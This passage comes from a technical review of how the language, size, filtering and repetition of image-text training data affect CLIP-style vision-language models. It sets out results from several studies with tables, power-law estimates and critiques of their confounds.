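English-only training gave the best ImageNet accuracy and the worst accuracy on the other three tests. One English-only model mistook Iran's Milad Tower for Canada's CN Tower. On Dollar Street, it scored 29.9% for households with incomes of up to $200 a month and 62.4% for the richest group. Training on translated data from all languages reduced this gap from 32.5 points to 27.4. Average accuracy on Dollar Street rose by only 1.4 points because it increased on pictures from Africa and South America but fell on those from Europe and North America.

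Pouget and colleagues also checked whether the image encoders had learned different things. They trained a linear classifier on each encoder's features, using 25 examples per country, to predict which country a GeoDE photograph came from. Accuracy was 23.2% with the English-only encoder and 36.5% with the encoder trained on translated data. This test doesn't use the text encoder, so unfamiliar names can't explain the difference.

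They then tried to recover ImageNet accuracy by switching datasets during training or mixing them throughout, keeping the total number of training steps the same.

| Training data | ImageNet | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 70.4% | 43.8% |
| Translated only | 68.2% | 49.5% |
| Translated, then English for the last sixth | 70.3% | 45.9% |
| English, then translated for the last sixth | 68.5% | 46.2% |
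| English, then translated for the last third | 68.4% | 49.2% |
| Mixed, five parts English to one part translated | 70.3% | 46.4% |
| Mixed, equal parts | 69.7% | 48.3% |

A short period of English training at the end recovered nearly all the lost ImageNet accuracy but kept only about 2 of the 5.6 points gained on landmarks. Mixing the data gave similar or slightly better results, though it requires training a new model from scratch. Pouget and colleagues argue that models that start with English data don't fully catch up on diverse tests. The landmark results support this only when the second stage is short, because spending a third of training on translated data nearly closed the gap.

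The trade-off between ImageNet and the diverse tests was weaker with a quality filter. In a smaller experiment, a filter trained on many languages discarded about 60% of the data. Using translated data then lowered the ImageNet score by 0.6 points but raised the landmarks score by 2.5 and the Dollar Street score by 2.2. The GeoDE score did not change.

### When worldwide data stops lowering English accuracy

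Chuang and colleagues removed the language filter without translating the captions. They selected pairs by search term, as OpenAI had, but made a separate list of terms for each language from Wikipedia and WordNet. A pair that matches a term is kept for that term with probability

p = min(1, t / count)

where count is the number of matches for the term and t is the limit for that language. They set t so that rare terms supplied 6% of the matches in every language, the same share as in English. This detail matters because a limit suited to English is too high for a language with less data, and its common terms then dominate. In a test with a small ViT-B/32 model, separate limits raised ImageNet accuracy from 61.1% to 64.7%, still short of the 67.5% from English data alone.

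The main experiments used two larger encoders, ViT-L/14 and the still larger ViT-H/14.

| Encoder | Training data | Samples seen | ImageNet | Landmarks | Dollar Street | GeoDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | English | 13 billion | 79.5% | – | – | – |
| ViT-L/14 | Worldwide | 29 billion | 78.8% | – | – | – |
| ViT-H/14 | English | 13 billion | 80.4% | 52.8% | 37.2% | 93.4% |
| ViT-H/14 | Non-English | 17 billion | 71.4% | 68.6% | 35.7% | 91.7% |
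| ViT-H/14 | Worldwide | 13 billion | 79.5% | 65.8% | 37.2% | 94.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | Worldwide | 29 billion | 81.3% | 69.0% | 37.9% | 93.4% |

Worldwide data lowered ImageNet accuracy unless the encoder was large enough and training ran 2.3 times as long, which kept the number of English samples at about 13 billion. With equal training length, worldwide data lowered the larger encoder's ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 points and raised its landmark score by 13.

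Chuang and colleagues conclude that English and non-English data help each other at this scale. However, the supporting comparison also more than doubles the amount of training, and it includes no English-only model trained on 29 billion samples. Such a model might have gained as much on ImageNet. With a fixed budget, worldwide data still slightly reduced ImageNet performance, even with the larger encoder.

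### Different images or more unique data

Removing a language filter brings in different pictures but also reduces repetition, and either change could explain the gains.

In the medium pool, the top-20% selections with original and translated captions each had 25.6 million pairs, and the models made five passes over each. The 1.3-point gain on ImageNet and the 2.1-point gain on GeoDE's worst region therefore can't come from having more unique pairs. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that keeping the top 40% of original pairs, which doubles the dataset, lowered ImageNet accuracy to 26.7%. That control is weaker because the additional pairs had lower scores.

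The large web experiments support the same conclusion. At equal budgets, ImageNet accuracy fell while landmark accuracy rose, whereas more unique data should have helped on both. English pairs were probably not scarce at that scale either. Chuang and colleagues cite a study in which enlarging WebLI from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs gave mixed results on English tests.

There is also direct evidence that the pictures differ. Nguyen and colleagues trained classifiers to tell images with English captions from the rest, and the classifiers were right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some images were easy to classify because they contained logos or visible text, but most of the easily classified ones showed ordinary scenes and objects.

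The captions differ too, so the benefit may not come from the images alone. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the translated captions in the top 20% with captions from BLIP2, ImageNet accuracy fell from 32.9% to 28.3%, and accuracy on GeoDE's worst region fell from 70.9% to 69.6%. They infer that diverse images may not be enough without diverse captions. But BLIP2 had little multilingual training and may describe unfamiliar objects badly. A better control would also use BLIP2 captions for the images selected with original captions, so that any remaining difference between the two models would come from the images or from how well BLIP2 describes them.

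The English-only selection may have done worse because it had less unique data. It had 16.0 million pairs, so the model made eight passes over it, compared with five over the translated selection. Keeping more of the English pairs brought in worse ones. DataComp's large pool should contain about 400 million English pairs. Selecting 25.6 million of them at the same score threshold as the translated selection would equalize repetition and show how much of the 4.6-point gap on ImageNet comes from language.

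## More data from the same source

Removing a language filter or adding an outside dataset changes both the content and the size of a training set. Random samples of different sizes from one collection have the same composition, so comparing models trained on them isolates the effect of size.

### Random subsets at a fixed budget

Gadre and colleagues trained models on random subsets of DataComp's pool, from 1% to 75%, without changing the number of samples seen. Smaller subsets never did better than larger ones, but accuracy fell sharply only when the subset was a small fraction of the pool.

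Keeping only the 30% of image-text pairs with the highest CLIP scores usually beat keeping more. A random 30% would be repeated just as often during training, so the gain must come from which pairs the filter keeps.

Training on more pairs also raises accuracy on shifted images. But the models trained on a tenth of the medium pool and on all of it lie on almost the same trend line, so the additional pairs didn't make the model more robust at a given level of accuracy.

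### Data and training have to grow together

Cherti and colleagues varied the size of LAION and the length of training separately. The table gives the average accuracy of a ViT-B/32 over 35 classification tasks, which include ImageNet's shifted versions.

| Samples seen | 80 million pairs | 400 million pairs | 2.3 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 38.1% | 41.5% | 43.7% |
| 13 billion | 42.3% | 46.2% | 45.5% |
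| 34 billion | 42.1% | 46.4% | 50.7% |

With the smallest dataset, results stopped improving after 13 billion samples, or about 160 passes through the data. With the middle one, they barely improved between 13 and 34 billion. The largest dataset gave clearly better results only in the longest runs, so stopping at 13 billion samples would have made a sixfold increase in data look useless.

LAION-400M and LAION-2B came from separate runs of one collection procedure, so they might have differed in more than size. To check, the researchers trained the same encoder on a random 400 million pairs from LAION-2B. It reached 63.6% on ImageNet, compared with 63.4% for LAION-400M. This gap was smaller than the difference between two identical training runs.

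### Power laws for two datasets

Cherti and colleagues also fitted a power law to the error rate E as a function of training compute C:

E = β · C^α

They sorted the models by compute, took the best model in each range, and fitted a straight line to the logarithms. As in the learning curves for the six web sources, the constant sets the height of the line and the exponent α sets its steepness, but here α is negative. A dataset with a more negative α has an advantage that grows with compute.

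| Test | α, LAION | α, OpenAI's data | Error left after ten times the compute, LAION | Error left after ten times the compute, OpenAI's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −0.11 | −0.16 | 78% | 69% |
| Shifted ImageNet sets | −0.13 | −0.24 | 74% | 58% |
| COCO retrieval | −0.08 | −0.05 | 83% | 89% |
| Flickr30k retrieval | −0.19 | −0.10 | 65% | 79% |

The trend is steeper for OpenAI's data on classification and for LAION on retrieval, but the comparison is uneven. OpenAI released only three Vision Transformers of this kind, all trained on the same 400 million pairs for about 13 billion samples, so their compute differs only because their encoders differ. The LAION models also differ in data size and length of training.

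The published accuracies allow a closer comparison, between models trained on 13 billion samples drawn from about 400 million pairs. The LAION model trails OpenAI's on ImageNet by 0.4 points with the ViT-B/32 and by 2.8 points with the ViT-L/14. Those accuracies imply exponents of roughly −0.125 for LAION and −0.165 for OpenAI's data, so most of the difference in slope remains. However, this slope describes the effect of increasing model size, and nobody outside OpenAI can test the effect of adding more pairs of the same kind.

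Cherti and colleagues suspect that the selection methods explain the difference. OpenAI looked for captions containing its search terms, which may have brought its data closer to ImageNet, while LAION kept pairs whose image and caption matched well, which is what retrieval tests. DataComp's filtering results offer some support for this. At the large scale, text matching raised ImageNet accuracy but lowered the average retrieval score from 41.9% to 35.2%, while LAION-2B's rule raised both, with retrieval reaching 49.5%. These results come from a single budget, so they don't show whether the selection method changes how quickly performance improves as the budget grows.

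A steep power law also isn't the same thing as high effective robustness. If error on both kinds of test follows a power law in compute, dividing the exponents removes compute:

shifted error ∝ (ImageNet error)^(α_shifted/α_ImageNet)

The power is about 1.2 for LAION and 1.5 for OpenAI's data. Scaling up a model moves it along this curve, so its accuracy under distribution shift improves even if the curve doesn't move. The 1.5 figure is uncertain because it comes from few models and because the average includes ImageNet-A, where strong models gain unusually fast.

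The absolute gains are large in any case. With LAION-2B and 34 billion samples, replacing the ViT-B/32 with a ViT-L/14 raised accuracy by 8.7 points on ImageNet, 9.6 on ImageNet-Sketch, 10.9 on ImageNet-R and 16.7 on ObjectNet. Large web samples may contain more copies of the test images, but these seem to have little effect on accuracy. Cherti and colleagues' software flagged about 5% of ImageNet-Sketch and 4% of ImageNet-R as duplicates of LAION-400M images, and removing them from the tests changed the accuracy of a ViT-H/14 by about a tenth of a point or less.

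### What nine times the compute buys

Gadre and colleagues compared DataComp-1B with the LAION datasets, measuring compute in multiply-accumulate operations (one multiplication and one addition).

| Training data | Pairs | Encoder | Samples seen | Operations | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 0.4 billion | ViT-L/14 | 13 billion | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 72.8% |
| LAION-2B | 2.3 billion | ViT-L/14 | 13 billion | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 73.1% |
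| LAION-2B | 2.3 billion | ViT-H/14 | 34 billion | 6.5 × 10²¹ | 78.0% |
| LAION-2B | 2.3 billion | ViT-g/14 | 34 billion | 9.9 × 10²¹ | 78.5% |
| DataComp-1B | 1.4 billion | ViT-L/14 | 13 billion | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 79.2% |

At equal compute, training on almost six times as much LAION data added 0.3 points. Switching to the smaller but better-filtered DataComp-1B added 6.1 points. The largest LAION model used nine times as much compute as the DataComp-1B model and scored slightly lower.

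The LAION power law gives a similar estimate. With its exponent of −0.11, cutting the ViT-L/14's error from 26.9% to 20.8% to match DataComp-1B would take about ten times the compute. The law seems slightly optimistic at this size, because Cherti and colleagues used it to predict 79.1% accuracy for the ViT-g/14, which scored lower.

In DataComp, filtering appears to have lowered error without making it fall faster as compute grew. Between the large and xlarge scales, compute grew by a factor of about 42. Error fell from 54.1% to 27.7% without a filter and from 36.9% to 20.8% with the combined filter, which gives scaling exponents for error against compute of about −0.18 and −0.15. This evidence is weak because each trend has only two points and the encoder also changed between scales. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* warns that comparing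 a few selected points can mislead, especially at small scales, and recommends fitting whole curves at matched compute.

### From one billion pairs to a hundred billion

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web without filtering for quality or language. They trained SigLIP models on the full set and on random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs. Every model in the table has a ViT-H/14 encoder and was trained on 100 billion samples, counting repeats, so training made a hundred passes over the smallest set and one over the largest.

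| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 74.4% | 75.1% |
| COCO, finding the caption | 51.4% | 58.0% | 57.5% |
| Dollar Street, naming the object | 50.0% | 51.4% | 52.6% |
| GeoDE, naming the object | 94.0% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Landmarks | 51.9% | 59.9% | 61.2% |
| Dollar Street, locating the photograph | 35.4% | 40.9% | 46.3% |
| GeoDE, naming the country | 43.1% | 49.8% | 52.4% |
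| Retrieval, seven rarer languages | 13.4% | 26.3% | 29.1% |
| Retrieval, other languages | 46.6% | 56.9% | 58.2% |

When the training data grew from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs, scores on the standard Western benchmarks hardly changed (p = 0.9), while scores on the tests of cultural diversity improved (p = 0.002). Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to better coverage of rare concepts. Telugu, for example, makes up 0.036% of the data, which is about 3.6 million pairs out of 10 billion and 36 million out of 100 billion.

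Most of the cultural gain, however, is in identifying where a photograph was taken, using a classifier trained on ten examples per place. Accuracy at naming household objects on Dollar Street rose by only 1.2 points, and with the smaller ViT-L/16 it fell by 0.9. The gap between the poorest and richest households stayed at about 32 points with the ViT-H/14. Ten times more data evidently helped the encoder distinguish places, but it did little to improve recognition of objects such as stoves in poor households.

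Changing the mix of training data can bring some of the benefits of adding more. When Wang and colleagues raised each of the seven rarer languages to 1% of the training data, retrieval improved in those languages and got slightly worse in the others.

The ViT-H/14 trained on 100 billion unfiltered pairs also scored 4 points lower on ImageNet than the smaller ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B. The comparison is confounded because Wang and colleagues trained on many languages and dropped half the input tokens to save computation. They didn't test ImageNet's shifted versions, so it is unclear whether the extra data would help with sketches or unusual viewpoints.

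### Filtering and the length of training

DataComp ties the training budget to the size of the pool, so its results don't show whether keeping 30% of the pool is still best when training runs longer. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* kept the medium pool of 128 million pairs and varied the training budget from 32 million to 640 million samples. At 128 million samples, a LAION-style filter that kept 10% of the pool beat no filtering by an average of 7.5 points across 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million samples, when the model had seen each selected pair more than 30 times, the unfiltered pool did better.

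The best threshold moved in the same direction. With 32 million samples, keeping the top 10–20% by CLIP score worked best and keeping 40% worked worst. With 640 million, the order reversed.

Their explanation is a power law whose exponent weakens with repetition. Error starts out falling as n^b, where n is the number of samples seen and b is negative, and during the k-th pass the exponent is only b · δ^(k−1), with δ below one. Leaving out any error that training can't remove, error after k passes is

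E_k = E₁ · ∏ (j/(j − 1))^(b · δ^(j−1)), with j running from 2 to k

If b = −0.2 and δ = 0.8, for example, ten passes leave 78% of the error that remained after one pass, whereas ten times as many new pairs of the same quality would leave 63%. For a poorer source with b = −0.12, ten times as many new pairs would leave 76%. Error therefore falls by a slightly larger proportion with new pairs from the poorer source than with repeated passes over the better one, even though each of the poorer source's pairs was less useful to begin with.

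The crossover at around 30 passes may not hold for larger pools. The number of possible comparisons in contrastive training grows with the square of the dataset's size, so the researchers expect the crossover to come after more passes in a larger pool. This fits DataComp, where ten passes over a tenth of the pool did less harm at the large scale than at the medium scale.

Repetition can't fully explain why filters lose their advantage. Wang and colleagues compared three sets of 5 billion pairs: random English pairs, pairs selected by OpenAI's ViT-L/14, and pairs selected by a classifier they trained to spot mismatched captions. The sets were the same size, so the ViT-L models trained on them repeated pairs equally often. The last three columns give accuracies after 30 billion samples.

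| Selection | ImageNet, 1 billion samples | ImageNet, 30 billion samples | Dollar Street, location | Dollar Street, objects | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random English pairs | 65.3% | 75.7% | 27.5% | 50.6% | 55.8% |
| CLIP score | 68.8% | 76.1% | 17.2% | 48.6% | 53.6% |
| Classifier | 65.5% | 73.6% | 12.2% | 52.9% | 29.8% |

The CLIP filter's lead on ImageNet shrank from 3.5 points to 0.4. It was still 1.8 points at 20 billion samples, so some of the final drop may be noise. The filter also lowered the score for locating Dollar Street photographs by 10 points. Most of these results support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that quality filters reduce cultural diversity, but training on the classifier's selection gave the best results for naming Dollar Street's objects.

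For language models, too, the best share of a data pool to keep appears to grow with compute (C). *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) estimates that this share grows as C^0.25 for one web collection and C^0.14 for another. Ten times the compute would then multiply the share by about 1.8 or 1.4. At the largest budget considered, the estimates were the top 30% of one pool and the top 10% of the other, so a threshold tuned on one pool may not suit another. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* reports that the number of model parameters also matters, an interaction that the CLIP study did not identify.

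The web supplies fewer well-filtered image-text pairs than its size suggests. Gadre and colleagues tried to download fewer than half of the candidate pairs they found in Common Crawl, and 13.1 billion passed their checks. If the rest had yielded pairs at the same rate, the whole archive would have provided about 29 billion, which the combined filter would have reduced to about 3 billion. A training run ten times as long as DataComp's largest would use each of those pairs roughly 40 times. Common Crawl has grown since, but a developer planning such a run would probably need a looser filter or another source.
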